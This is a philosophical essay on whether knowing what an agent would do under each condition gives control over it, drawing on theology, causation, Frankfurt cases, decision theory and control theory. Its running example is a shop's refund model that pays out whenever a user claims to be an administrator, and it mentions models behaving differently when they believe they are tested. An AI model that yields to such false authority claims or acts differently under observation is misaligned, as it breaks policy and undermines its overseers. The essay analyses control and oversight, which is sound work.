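# Does Knowing What an AI System Would Do Under Each Condition Amount to Control Over It?

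## What it means to know what an agent would do under each condition

Philosophers, theologians and engineers have asked what a person gains by knowing how an agent would respond to every situation it might meet. An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts, such as a human being, an animal or a piece of software. In *An Anti-Molinist Argument*, Adams (1991) wrote that someone who wanted to become emperor of the world, and knew how every possible free creature would respond to every possible combination of incentives, "would probably not need omnipotence" to do it.

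Adams, a philosopher of religion, was introducing the doctrine of middle knowledge, which holds that God knew, before deciding what to create, what each possible free creature would do in each circumstance. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Middle Knowledge* traces the doctrine to the sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina. Adams himself doubted that such knowledge exists, but his remark is still a good place to start because it assumes the would-be emperor has more than knowledge. He also needs incentives to hand out and a way of getting them to the right people in time, and without these he could not rule anyone.

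Companies that build language models try them on large numbers of prompts before release, and so learn a good deal about what the models would do under different conditions. How much control this gives them depends partly on what they know and partly on what else they can do.

### The response table

The chapter *Intelligent Agents* in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* describes computer science's standard representation of what an agent would do under each condition. An "agent function" assigns an action to every percept sequence, meaning every complete history of what the agent has perceived so far. The function can be written as a table that pairs each history with an action. The textbook's example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which sucks up the dirt if its square is dirty and moves to the other square if its square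 is clean. Even for this machine, the table is infinitely long unless the length of the histories is limited.

An experimenter could in principle fill in the table without examining the agent's internals, by trying every history and recording what the agent does. The table describes the agent from outside, and Russell and Norvig stress that it is distinct from the program running inside. Quite different programs can produce the same table, so a person could know every row without knowing why the agent behaves that way or how to make it behave differently.

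A response table, as used here, is the full list of what an agent would do under each condition, or mathematically, a function f from conditions to actions. A condition includes more than a history of percepts. It covers everything about a situation that affects what the agent does, including what the agent believes about it. For example, if a model would respond differently to the same request when it believes it is being tested than when it believes it is in real use, those are two conditions.

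Take a language model that answers customers of an online shop and has the power to issue refunds. A customer wants a refund that the shop's policy does not allow. The model's response table looks like this:

| Condition | What the model does |
|---|---|
| The user asks politely | Keeps to the policy |
| The user asks urgently | Keeps to the policy |
| The user claims to be an administrator | Issues the refund |

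The rows must not overlap, so the first two cover only users who don't claim to be an administrator, and the last covers everyone who does, whatever their tone. The model can also hand a case to a human staff member, but it doesn't do so under any of the conditions.

This three-row table is simplified. A real one would need a row for every wording, every earlier turn in the conversation and every set of instructions the shop might give the model, all of which the three rows hold fixed. The table also leaves out chance. Language models usually choose their words by a weighted random draw, so the same request can get different answers. Russell and Norvig point out that for such agents, the experimenter has to try each history many times and record how probable each action is. Each entry in the table is then a set of probabilities. The refund model's entries are single actions, so a person who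 knows them is in the best possible position to predict what the model will do.

### Knowing the table and knowing the act

Conditional foreknowledge means knowing the response table, which lists what the agent would do under each condition, while unconditional foreknowledge means knowing what the agent will do. Adams makes the same distinction in theology between middle knowledge, which concerns what would happen under various conditions, "many of which will never be actual", and what he calls simple foreknowledge, which concerns what will happen.

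A person can know what a model would do under each condition without knowing what it will actually do, and vice versa. Suppose the shop's support manager has memorized the refund table. On Monday morning she can answer any "what if" about the first customer of the day, but she cannot say whether that customer will get any money, because she does not know who will write or how. Her colleague has learned from a source that is never wrong that the model's first reply on Monday will keep to the policy. But he does not know whether the customer will be polite or urgent, and it has not occurred to him that a claim to be an administrator would change the reply. For all he knows, the model never refunds anybody.

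Let c\* be the condition that will actually occur. The colleague knows only the single action f(c\*), while the manager knows f. If she also learns c\*, she can find f(c\*) by looking along the row. She can sometimes predict the reply from less. If she learns only that the first customer will not claim to be an administrator, that is enough, because the polite row and the urgent row have the same entry. The colleague cannot work out f from f(c\*), because one action is compatible with a vast number of different tables. He could see his prediction come true without learning how to get a refund out of the model.

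Unconditional foreknowledge therefore lets the colleague know what to expect from the agent, while conditional foreknowledge gives the manager a list of things to try when she wants something from it. She may still lack the means to try them.

### What would happen and what tends to happen

People can easily mistake a record of which actions tend to go along with which conditions for knowledge of the table. Woodward (2007) uses the example of a barometer in discussing what it is for one thing to cause another. Atmospheric pressure affects both the reading on the dial and the chance of a storm, so the reading is a good guide to storms but does not cause them, and forcing the needle down by hand will not produce one. If someone changes the pressure, however, the reading and the weather will both change, and an onlooker might wrongly conclude that the dial changed the weather.

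The shop could make the same mistake with its own records. Suppose that people who pretend to be administrators tend to write in a hurry, so that eight in ten of the urgent messages in the log include the claim and hardly any of the polite ones do. An analyst who has never seen the response table would find that refunds follow urgent messages about eight times in ten, and could use urgency to predict refunds well. But a customer who read the analyst's figures and retyped a polite request in capital letters would get the policy again instead of a refund, because the refunds were triggered by the claim to be an administrator, not by the urgency that usually came with it.

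Each entry in a response table has to give what the agent would do if somebody brought the condition about. This is a stronger claim than a frequency in a log, and establishing it usually takes a different method. The experimenter in Russell and Norvig's account does better than the shop's analyst because she sets the history and then watches what the agent does. Experiments can still go wrong in the way Woodward describes, if setting one thing changes another that the experimenter had not thought about.

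This is also where knowledge of an agent comes closest to control over it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a family of theories that start from the commonsense idea that people could exploit causal relationships for manipulation and control. Very roughly, if C causes E, and if I can manipulate C in the right way, then I have a way of changing E. A response table shows which conditions cause which behavior, but not whether anyone can manipulate those conditions.

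### What a given person can bring about

The second "if" concerns the person rather than the agent. A condition is accessible to a person if that person can bring it about. An action is reachable for that person if the agent would perform it under at least one accessible condition. If C(p) is the set of conditions accessible to a person p, the set of actions reachable for p consists of all f(c) with c in C(p).

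A customer who can type anything into the chat window can bring about all three conditions in the refund table, and so can get the model either to keep to the policy or to pay. If the shop replaces the chat window with a form that only lets the customer choose a tone from a menu, the customer can bring about two conditions but get only one action. They may know the table perfectly and have a real choice of tone, but the model will do the same thing whichever they pick. None of the three conditions leads the model to hand over to a human, so nobody can get a handover by choosing among them. Adams describes this limit in the case of God, who, even if omnipotent, could not get a creature to perform an action by choosing circumstances in which the creature would not perform it.

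The psychologist John B. Watson lacked both knowledge and access when he tried to control the behavior of birds. In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, Watson (1913) gave psychology the single theoretical goal of "the prediction and control of behavior". He looked forward to a finished science in which one could predict the response from the stimuli, which is close to having a response table for every organism. But when he was sent to study some species of birds on the Tortugas, he tried to produce their responses at will and mostly failed. He blamed his attempts to work out which stimuli produced which responses, calling them "crude indeed". He also reports that he could not control the birds' food and water, their social relations, or the light and temperature in the field. He did control the birds "in a measure" by using the nest and the egg or young as stimuli.

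Better knowledge would have solved only part of this problem. If Watson had known what every bird on the island would do under each condition, he could have made the best use of the nest and the egg, but he still could not have controlled the weather.

In other cases, someone can influence an agent's behavior while knowing very little about what it would do under each condition. Russell and Norvig retell the story of the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check that all is well, and then pulls the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp goes back to the dragging step and continues from there, even after dozens of such interruptions. To make her repeat the step, the entomologist needs to know roughly one row of the table that lists her response to each condition, and to be close enough to move the caterpillar.

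### Three ways to take the question

Control is, roughly, the ability to choose among outcomes and reliably bring about the chosen one. The question of whether knowing what an agent would do under each condition "amounts to" control in this sense can mean at least three things.

It can mean that the knowledge is sufficient for control, so anyone who knows the table controls the agent. One clear case of somebody who knows the table but lacks control would refute this. The customer with the tone menu seems to be such a case, at least for refunds.

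The claim can mean that the knowledge is necessary for control. A counterexample would then be someone who controls an agent without knowing what it would do under each condition. Taken strictly, the claim looks too strong. The entomologist can control a wasp without knowing what wasps do in the rain, and a customer who has stumbled on the administrator trick can get refunds at will without knowing how the model treats polite people. A more plausible version requires knowing only the part of the table that connects what a person can do with what that person wants.

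The claim that such knowledge amounts to control can also mean that the two are the same thing. This is the strongest reading. If it were true, the knowledge would be both necessary and sufficient for control, but the reverse does not hold, since two things can always occur together and still be distinct. Francis Bacon's equation of knowledge with power sounds like a claim of this sort. In *Novum Organum* (1620), as translated by Artis in *Trinitarian Roots of Francis Bacon's Pragmatism*, he writes that human knowledge and power "coincide" because "ignorance of the cause means the effect is ...". This reason supports the view that people cannot produce an effect without knowing its cause. It does not show that whoever knows the cause can produce the effect, since astronomers can know what causes an eclipse without being able to produce one.

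All three readings concern somebody's control over an agent, which is different from the agent's control over its own actions. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) proposes that a mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if the person would not have acted without it, and would act the same way with it in other similar circumstances. The paper extends the idea to analogues of mental states in AI systems. The refund model might meet this condition if some internal state that functions as a belief about administrators drives its refunds, but that would not change how much influence the customers, the manager and the developers have over it.

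### What might have to be added

If the table alone does not amount to control, control requires something more. The four main candidates act at different places.

One way to control what an agent does is to choose the condition c it faces without changing f, the function from conditions to responses. The shop does this when it decides what customers may type. Another way is to make the agent. A language model's f results from the data, rewards and instructions its developers used in training, and developers who change those can replace f with a different function. They might produce a model that hands doubtful cases to a human, which no customer could achieve by rewording a request.

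Someone who is ready to intervene acts later, on the outcome. The support manager might let every message reach the model unchanged but keep the power to stop a refund before the money leaves the account. Knowing the table would help her here too, by showing her which conversations to watch.

The remaining candidate is accountability, which means that one party must explain its conduct to another, who can judge it and impose consequences. The head of the shop, for example, may have to answer to its owners for every improper refund. That duty may give the head a strong motive to acquire one of the other powers, but by itself it does not change the condition, change the table or stop a payment.

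## What control requires, tested on a perfect predictor who does nothing

An astronomer can know to the second when the Moon's shadow will reach southern Spain on 2 August 2027 without controlling the eclipse. She can also work out where the shadow would fall if the Moon were a thousand kilometers further along its orbit, if the Earth turned a little more slowly, or if the Sun, Earth and Moon were arranged in any other way. If a response table can describe things that are not agents, she knows the whole table, and she knows which row will apply. Yet the eclipse would happen in exactly the same way if she knew none of this.

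She cannot change which row applies, because the Sun, Earth and Moon are arranged the same way in every condition she can bring about. She can therefore reach only one result.

Prediction without control is also possible with an AI system, so the point doesn't depend on the Moon having no mind. Suppose a spectator has memorized the response table of the online shop's refund model and watches its conversations on a screen, but can't type anything, stop a payment or retrain the model. She will correctly expect a refund whenever a user claims to be an administrator, but the refunds would go out without her too.

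The astronomer's knowledge lets her control whether she sees the eclipse, since she can book a hotel under the path of the shadow. Wheeler gives a similar example in *Autonomy*, a chapter on self-governing machines: a soccer player who knows enough about the wind to bend a free kick into the goal. The player controls the kick without controlling the wind. People who call knowledge power often have this sort of case in mind, and it is easy to mistake this kind of control for control over the thing predicted.

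### Driving, coasting and guiding

In *Elbow Room* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a controller is someone who can drive the controlled thing into whichever of its normal states the controller wants it to be in. The definition is limited to normal states because a motorist controls her car even though she can't make it fly. By this definition, the astronomer doesn't control the Moon, because she can't change its state. A customer who can type anything to the refund model has partial control, since he can get a payment or a refusal but never a handover to a human.

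For Dennett, a controller can control something without controlling everything that acts on it. Wheeler, summarizing the book, points out that people control their movements despite gravity, temperature and wind. He also takes from Dennett the idea that one can sometimes control a self-controlling agent by controlling outside factors that lead it, through its own mechanisms, to act predictably. Someone who had the response table and could set the conditions could control the system this way, but the spectator has only the table.

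Causing something is not enough for control either. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, separates the two by contrasting remote control with ballistic trajectories. A gunner causes the whole flight of a cannonball but can't correct it after firing, whereas the pilot of a radio-controlled plane can keep correcting its flight until it lands. A gunner who knew exactly where the ball would land for every angle of the barrel could choose where it landed, but only before he fired.

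A person can control something while doing nothing, so the astronomer's inaction doesn't show that she lacks control. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt described a driver who coasts downhill without touching the wheel or the brake because he is happy with the car's speed and direction. Frankfurt held that the driver still guides the car, because he is prepared to intervene and in a position to do so. A passenger in the back seat might know the hill and the car just as well and correctly predict every bend in the car's path. Neither of them steers, but only the driver can intervene, because the passenger can't reach the pedals.

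In *The Value of Moral Responsibility*, John Martin Fischer (1999) distinguishes two kinds of control. Regulative control requires genuinely accessible alternatives. An agent can have guidance control without any alternatives, provided that he guides his behavior in the way people do when they act freely. In Fischer's terms, an agent can control his behavior without having control over it. Fischer and Mark Ravizza give guidance control two requirements. The behavior must come from a mechanism that is the agent's own, and that mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons, so that it would lead to different behavior in at least some situations where there was good reason for it.

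The spectator has neither kind of control over the refund model, because the refunds don't come from any mechanism of hers and she has no alternatives to choose among. But she is unusually well placed to judge whether someone else has guidance control. Whether a mechanism responds to reasons depends on what it would do if the reasons were different, which is the sort of thing a response table records. She could look up whether an agent would have acted differently given a better reason, and so settle part of the question about the agent's control.

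### Understanding as one part of control

On some accounts, control has several parts, which gives the spectator a better chance of counting as in control. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, argues that control can be more or less direct and more or less robust. A driver at the wheel controls the car's direction more directly than a passenger who instructs a chauffeur. People have hardly any direct control over their moods, but someone who knows that jazz or a run in the forest cheers them up can control their mood indirectly. A skilled driver has more robust control than a poor one, because the skilled driver can stay in control in bad weather or when tired, while the poor one may need sunshine and a good night's sleep.

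Nyholm also finds five dimensions of control in the literature, and says that there may be more:

- whether the thing fits one's values, wishes or instructions
- whether one understands it, and in how much detail
- whether one can monitor it
- whether one can intervene, and how precisely, often and easily
- whether one can change, update or stop it

The astronomer does well on this list. She understands the eclipse completely and can monitor it with a telescope. If she is looking forward to it, it also fits her wishes. If each dimension added its own amount of control, she would have a fair degree of control over the Moon, which is absurd. It makes more sense to treat understanding as an aid to someone who can also intervene. A person with no power to intervene in something, change it or stop it has no control over it, however well she scores on the other dimensions.

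Nyholm's remark that the dimensions may be spread across several people fits this reading. The spectator could call a colleague who can stop payments and tell him which conversations to watch. Together they might control the refunds quite well, partly through her knowledge. If he stopped answering her calls, they would lose that control, even though she would know as much as before.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start from the person's goals, not the thing controlled. They define people as in control if they can choose goals that are within reach but "not a foregone conclusion", and can reliably reach them. They point out that a farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will still go hungry, so influence over things is not the same as getting what one wants.

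Without the phrase about foregone conclusions, the astronomer would count as being in control of the eclipse, because she could announce a total eclipse on 2 August 2027 as her goal and achieve it with perfect reliability. A foregone conclusion has to mean an outcome that is certain whatever the person does. If it meant anything certain to happen, a controller who never failed would not count as being in control, because whatever he aimed at would be certain. The eclipse will happen whatever the astronomer does, but she can be in control of whether she sees it, since she could stay at home.

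Chin and colleagues name four requirements for being in control. Someone must be able to set and reset goals. There must be a working control loop, in which the person, or whatever the person uses to pursue the goal, senses what is going on, decides what to do and intervenes. There must be requisite variety, or enough capacity to deal with the disturbances that get in the way. And the goals of the system's parts must be sufficiently aligned with its higher-level goals. The spectator at the shop can set herself the goal of no improper refunds, and her sensing could hardly be better. She may even decide correctly which payments somebody ought to stop, but she has no way to act on that decision, so the control loop is broken.

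*Physical limits of inference* (2007) separates knowing from forcing in mathematical terms. It describes a device with a setting X and a conclusion Y, which is always yes or no. Let Γ be some feature of the world, let f be any yes-or-no question about Γ, and let b be either answer. Three relations between the device and Γ differ only in what the right choice of setting x guarantees:

| Relation | What holds when X = x |
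|---|---|
| Inference: for every f there is an x | Y = f(Γ) |
| Semi-control: for every f and b there is an x | f(Γ) = b |
| Control: for every f and b there is an x | Y = f(Γ) = b |

An astronomer has inference over an eclipse because she can calculate the right answer to any yes-or-no question about it. She cannot make the answer yes when it would otherwise be no. Someone flipping unlabeled switches in a power station might have semi-control over a town's lights without knowing which were on. Control requires both inference and semi-control, so on this definition anyone who controls something can also infer it, but the reverse does not hold.

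This is about the best case for saying that knowledge is part of control, but even here the knowledge required is limited to the feature being controlled. A device that controls whether a refund goes out must be able to determine correctly whether it will, but it doesn't need to predict what the refund model would do under conditions that nobody will ever bring about.

### Black, who would have stepped in

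In a 1969 paper, Frankfurt imagined a man called Black, who seems to have what the astronomer lacks but does as little as she does. Black wants another man, Jones, to make a certain choice. He is an excellent judge of what Jones is about to decide and will intervene only if Jones is going to choose differently. Jones makes the choice Black wants, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt used the story to attack the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise.

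Fischer (1982), in *Responsibility and Control*, gives a more detailed version. Black, a neurosurgeon, wants Jones to vote for Ronald Reagan. While removing a tumor from Jones's brain, he implants a mechanism connected to a computer that monitors Jones's thoughts. If Jones shows an inclination to decide to vote for Jimmy Carter, the computer makes him decide for Reagan and vote accordingly. If Jones decides for Reagan on his own, the computer only continues monitoring. Jones knows nothing about this, and he decides for Reagan on his own.

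| What Jones is inclined to do | His vote without the mechanism | His vote with the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for Reagan | Reagan | Reagan |
| Vote for Carter | Carter | Reagan |

A spectator could know every entry in the middle column, but Black has replaced the one entry he didn't like. The top row applies on election day, and the two columns agree there, so nobody watching Jones vote could tell whether the mechanism was there.

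The political philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that control can be held in reserve in this way. He often uses the example of a slave with a kind master. The master may never interfere, but the slave does as he likes only as long as the master is willing to let him. By this reasoning Black controls how Jones votes, because Jones can vote the way he wants only if he wants to vote for Reagan. Frankfurt's coasting driver supports the same conclusion, since he too would have acted if things had gone wrong.

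Others would say that Jones alone controls the act. He made up his own mind, and the same thoughts would have led him to the same vote without Black. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible for the act, and Fischer finds this plausible as long as the computer does not intervene. In Fischer's later terms, Jones has guidance control but not regulative control. Black did not guide the act, because his wishes and plans played no part in producing the vote.

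Much of this disagreement comes from comparing what happened with different alternatives. If Black had not cared about the election, Jones would still have voted for Reagan, which makes Black look irrelevant. But if Black had wanted Carter to win and programmed the computer accordingly, Jones would have voted for Carter. People who think of control as the ability to choose among outcomes will focus on the second comparison, where the vote depends on what Black wants, while people who want to know where this particular vote came from will focus on the first and attribute the vote to Jones.

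Fischer discusses a reply to Frankfurt by Peter van Inwagen, who distinguished the particular event of Jones's voting for Reagan from the fact that Jones votes for Reagan. Jones could not have prevented the fact, but van Inwagen argued that he could have prevented the particular event, because a vote brought about by the computer would have had different causes and so would have been a different event. Fischer doubts that a difference in causes always makes a different event. If the Emperor of Japan had ordered the attack on Pearl Harbor in slightly different words, he says, it seems odd to call the result a different attack. He also objects that even if something different could have happened, that doesn't mean Jones could have done otherwise on purpose, because the computer would have overridden his reasoning if he had leaned toward Carter.

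Fischer's second objection also applies to the astronomer. She can list all the ways the eclipse might have been different if the Moon had been elsewhere, but she can't bring any of them about. Black can bring about his alternatives because he has a goal, warning of Jones's choice early enough to act on, and a machine that works.

We can remove Black's machine and his foresight one at a time. Without the machine, he can predict Jones's vote but not change it. He still gets the result he wanted, but only by luck. With the machine but no foresight, he can force a vote for Reagan whatever Jones is thinking. That secures the outcome just as firmly, but Jones no longer votes on his own. So Black's control over the result comes from the machine, not his foresight. The foresight lets him keep that control while leaving Jones alone.

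Suppose Black knows weeks ahead that Jones will choose Reagan, so he implants nothing. Whether he still has control in reserve depends on what he could have done had he foreseen a vote for Carter. If he would have had time to operate, he could have secured a vote for Reagan. If Jones had no tumor and would never have let him operate, Black could only have watched, even though his knowledge and behavior are the same in both cases.

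### What prediction does to the agent's own control

Black took something away from Jones by putting a machine in his head. Whether merely predicting Jones would also have taken something away is a separate question. Christian List argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that predictability does not remove an agent's choice or control. List prefers not to drink alcohol, so he always orders a non-alcoholic drink at restaurants. His friends can predict this because they understand his reasons, but the choice is still up to him.

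List's account of difference-making causes explains why. He holds that an agent controls an action if its beliefs and intentions are difference-making causes of that action. In his example, he raises his arm to vote yes in a committee. Without the intention to vote yes, he would not have raised it, and with the same intention in similar circumstances, he would have raised it again. Both statements can be true even if a colleague has already written down how List will vote. A predictor who knows what List would do given each intention knows that both are true, so a correct prediction can depend on List's control over his arm.

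List thinks free will requires alternatives, but on his account an agent can have them even if its behavior is perfectly predictable, because what is possible depends on the level of description. A complete physical description of a computer's circuits may allow only one next step, while a description of the system's beliefs and goals leaves several open. Philosophers who think free will needs a physically open future will reply that these aren't real alternatives, but their objection is about determinism and would apply even if nobody were predicting anything.

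List thinks we should not attribute free will to a thermostat or a chess-playing computer, because we can explain what they do just as well without treating them as choosing. A perfect predictor with a complete response table could also predict a human without mentioning choice, but that doesn't seem to put the human in the same category as the thermostat. List is concerned with the best explanation, and a response table gives the action for each condition without explaining why the agent acts that way. He also treats the success of explanations that mention choice as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in, so the human's agency doesn't depend on whether the predictor needs those explanations.

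Prediction can still be dangerous to the agent. In his 2019 lecture, Dennett says that the variety of free will worth wanting does not require absolute unpredictability, but he thinks people need to keep their thinking private from those who would turn them into puppets. Wheeler mentions that it can be rational to leave a choice to chance to avoid being too predictable to a competitor. In both cases the harm comes from what the other party may do with the prediction, so a rival who foresaw every move but had no way to respond would be no threat.

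A designer can likewise predict a machine that learns without controlling it. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that agents acquire control by learning, and that the designers of an artificial agent give up control as the agent acquires it. His example is a simple program that defends a line against an attacker. The attacker shows an arrow before each move, and the program learns what the arrows mean by being rewarded for successful blocks. A designer who copied down all the program's probabilities after training could say how likely it was to go left on seeing a left arrow. But to regain any control, he would have to change the probabilities, because copying them down gives him none.

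### An action whose result is already fixed

The case is harder when the prediction has already been made and the outcome already depends on it. Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* asks how an agent could control a program that takes no inputs. Such a program's code determines its output, so there seems to be nothing left to control.

The post uses Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle in decision theory. A player may take one closed box or take that box together with a second one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. Nesov writes the whole situation as a program called world, which contains the agent's program and also a second program, the predictor, known to compute the same output as the agent. If the agent's output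 is 1 it takes one box, and if it is 2 it takes both. By reasoning about the code, the agent can prove two statements:

- agent = 1 ⇒ world = 1,000,000
- agent = 2 ⇒ world = 1,000

The agent then outputs 1. The output of world was always going to be 1,000,000, but the agent could not work that out before it had decided. A statement such as "agent = 1" is unusual because the agent can make it true by deciding, which also settles its consequences, including the payoff. Nesov calls this ambient control because the agent's decision affects the outcome wherever something computes the same decision, including inside the predictor.

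Even by this standard, which allows control over things that are already fixed, the astronomer can't control the eclipse. She can prove only that it will happen whatever she decides to do, so both of her statements end the same way, unlike the two in Newcomb's problem.

Many decision theorists would not call this control over the money, because the predictor filled the box before the agent chose, and on a causal view nothing the agent does now can change what is in it. This objection has force against the claim that the agent controls the prediction, but much less against the claim that it controls its own choice, which still comes from its reasoning about what it would get.

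Nesov's agent does depend on some ignorance of its own future action. Commenters on the post worry that the agent might prove in advance that it would not take both boxes. Because anything follows from a false assumption, it could then prove that taking both boxes would yield any sum at all, and its method of choosing would fail. One proposed remedy is to have the agent take any action it proves it will not take, which guarantees that a sound agent never finds such a proof. *Physical limits of inference* contains a related result, that no device can control itself. A machine that answers only yes or no can't correctly answer the question "Will your answer to this question be no?"

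An outsider does not face this difficulty. A commenter on Nesov's post notes that an external agent with more understanding could prove which action the agent will take. The outsider could have the proof before the agent began to reason, and as long as the agent didn't see it, the agent would go through the same steps and take the one box.

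## How much knowledge adds to the power to steer

Unlike the spectator, a customer in the online shop's chat can type messages to the refund model. If he also knows the model's response table, he will get what he wants far more often than a customer who doesn't. But the other customer could get any of the same responses, perhaps by accident.

This follows from the definition of the actions reachable for a person p, where C(p) is the set of conditions accessible to p:

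R(p) = {f(c) : c ∈ C(p)}

Mathematicians call R(p) the image of C(p) under f. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) uses the same word when the result depends on both an agent's act and the state of its environment. The image is then the set of possible worlds that can result from combining an available act with a possible environment.

The formula for R(p) has no term for what p knows, so a customer can reach the same actions whether he has memorized the table or never heard of it. He could reach a new action only through a new condition, and learning the table doesn't add to the conditions he can reach.

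Someone who knows what the system would do under each condition knows which condition to pick. Suppose two customers want a refund, and each can send one of three possible messages. The first knows that claiming to be an administrator works, so he always succeeds. The second picks a message at random and succeeds one time in three. Control involves reliably bringing about what one has chosen, so the first customer has more control over refunds, even though either could get the system to take the same actions. If the second customer could send three messages, and earlier attempts didn't affect later replies, he could make up for his ignorance by trying all three.

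That isn't always practical. Suppose the model issued refunds only to people who typed a secret password of twelve lowercase letters. Anyone with a keyboard could type it, but there are about 95 quadrillion possibilities. Learning the password still adds nothing to the set of reachable actions, but it turns a negligible chance of getting a refund into a certainty. Someone who counts a condition as accessible only if the person can bring it about on purpose might say that learning the password does enlarge the set.

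### What a forecast is worth and what a choice is worth

Suppose an outside firm handles the shop's refunds. Before each request arrives, the firm prepares for either a refund or a refusal. It gains 10 if the model then does what the firm prepared for, and it earns a fee of 5 for every refund, prepared for or not. The next request has a 0.5 probability of being polite, 0.3 of being urgent, and 0.2 of being a claim to be an administrator. The firm knows the response table throughout.

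If the firm doesn't know which request is coming, it should prepare for a refusal, because the expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9, compared with 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 3 if it prepares for a refund. If it learns the request in advance, it can always prepare correctly, and its expected payoff is 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 11. If it can choose the request, it will prepare for a refund, have somebody claim to be an administrator, and receive 10 + 5 = 15.

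| What the firm has besides the table | Best expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Only the probabilities of the requests | 9 |
| Knowledge of the coming request | 11 |
| Power to choose the request | 15 |

Decision analysts use "value of information" for the gain from learning something before acting, and "value of control" for the gain from being able to set it. Here the value of information is 2 and the value of control is 6. A firm that knows the coming request already predicts the model perfectly, so the other 4 points of the value of control come from making refunds happen more often, not from better prediction.

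Even if the shop offered the firm a thousand points for every case the model hands to a human, the three figures would stay the same, because no request makes the model hand a case over.

Choosing the request is always worth at least as much as knowing it, provided that choosing costs nothing and has no side effects. A person who knows the request gets the best available payoff for whichever request turns up, so their expected payoff is an average of those best payoffs. A person who chooses can get the highest of them every time, which is never below the average. The two can be equal, however. Without the fee for refunds, the three figures would be 8, 10 and 10, and a firm that only wanted to be ready for the request would gain nothing more by choosing it.

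The response table is worth different amounts in the three cases. A firm that had never seen it, and knew only that one request in five ended in a refund, would also prepare for a refusal and expect 9. Hearing that the next customer was in a hurry wouldn't help, because the firm wouldn't know how the model responds to hurried customers. The power to choose the request wouldn't help either. If the firm picked one of the three at random and prepared for a refusal, it would expect about 8.3, so it would do better to leave the choice to the customers. So for a single request, the table adds nothing to the first figure, 2 to the second and 6 to the third.

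Everitt, Fox and colleagues show how to look for both kinds of value in a causal influence diagram, a drawing in which arrows run from causes to effects and symbols mark an agent's decisions and payoffs. In their example, Mr Jones wants green grass and is deciding whether to turn on his sprinkler. The weather forecast has value of information for him, but the arrival of his newspaper has none. He would also benefit from controlling the weather, since an arrow leads from it to the grass. He can't control it, though, because no path of arrows leads from his sprinkler to the weather.

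Information can travel along an arrow in either direction, since wet ground is evidence of rain, but influence only travels forward. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish what an agent would like to control from what it is both able and willing to control. Something belongs in the second category only if it lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its payoff. As long as the firm's only decision is what to prepare for, it is in the same position as Mr Jones, because its payoff depends on a request it cannot influence.

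Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, applies the same idea to human oversight. An observation is material if losing it would lower the best payoff an agent can expect, as losing sight of the request would for the firm. But Carey suggests that when people say an overseer should be able to control a system, they presumably mean that the overseer's instructions have a causal effect on what the system does. By that test, an overseer would have no control if all her instructions led to the same action, as with the customer's tone menu, however well she knew the response table.

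### Controllable and observable systems

Engineers have long treated steering a system and finding out about it as separate problems. According to the teaching page *state space notebook*, a system is controllable if one can drive it from any state to any other, and observable if one can work out its whole internal state from its outputs.

For a linear system, in which effects add up and scale in proportion, each property has an exact test. Let x be a list of n numbers describing the state, u the inputs the operator chooses, and y the readings on her instruments. The matrices A, B and M describe how these are connected:

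- next state = Ax + Bu
- y = Mx

The system is controllable if the matrix [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, which means the inputs can push the state in n independent directions over n steps. It is observable if the matrix made by stacking M, MA, MA², …, MAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n, which means the readings over n steps determine all n numbers in the state.

The two tests look alike because, as nLab's *controllability and observability* explains, each system has a dual, obtained by transposing the matrices, and the original is controllable exactly when the dual is observable. But this relates two different systems, and a single system can have one property without the other. If two rooms exchange no heat, and one has a heater while the other has a thermometer, the operator can steer the temperature only in the first room and measure it only in the second.

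An engineer who runs these tests already knows A and B, so she knows what state would follow from every input in every state. Work in control theory usually starts from this kind of conditional foreknowledge. The tests may still show that she can't steer the system.

### How much control a bit of information can buy

Engineers call control without measurement open-loop and control with measurement closed-loop, or feedback. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much better feedback can be than open-loop control. They measured uncertainty in bits of entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A lamp that is equally likely to be on or off has one bit of entropy, and a lamp that is certainly off has none.

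The simplest example is a system with two states and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. A lamp in another room works this way if its button turns it off when it is on and on when it is off. Suppose the lamp is equally likely to be on or off. A person who can't see it gains nothing by pressing the button, since the odds stay the same. If she can see it, that one bit of information lets her press the button only when the lamp is on, so the lamp always ends up off and its disorder falls by one bit.

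If her view of the lamp is wrong one time in ten, the lamp ends up off nine times in ten. That leaves an entropy of about 0.47 bits, a reduction of 0.53 bits. This reduction equals the amount of information she had about the lamp from her faulty view.

The general result is an upper bound:

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open, max) + I(X;C)

The left side is the reduction in entropy that a controller achieves with feedback. The first term on the right is the greatest reduction possible without feedback, and I(X;C) is the information that the controller C has gathered about the system's state X.

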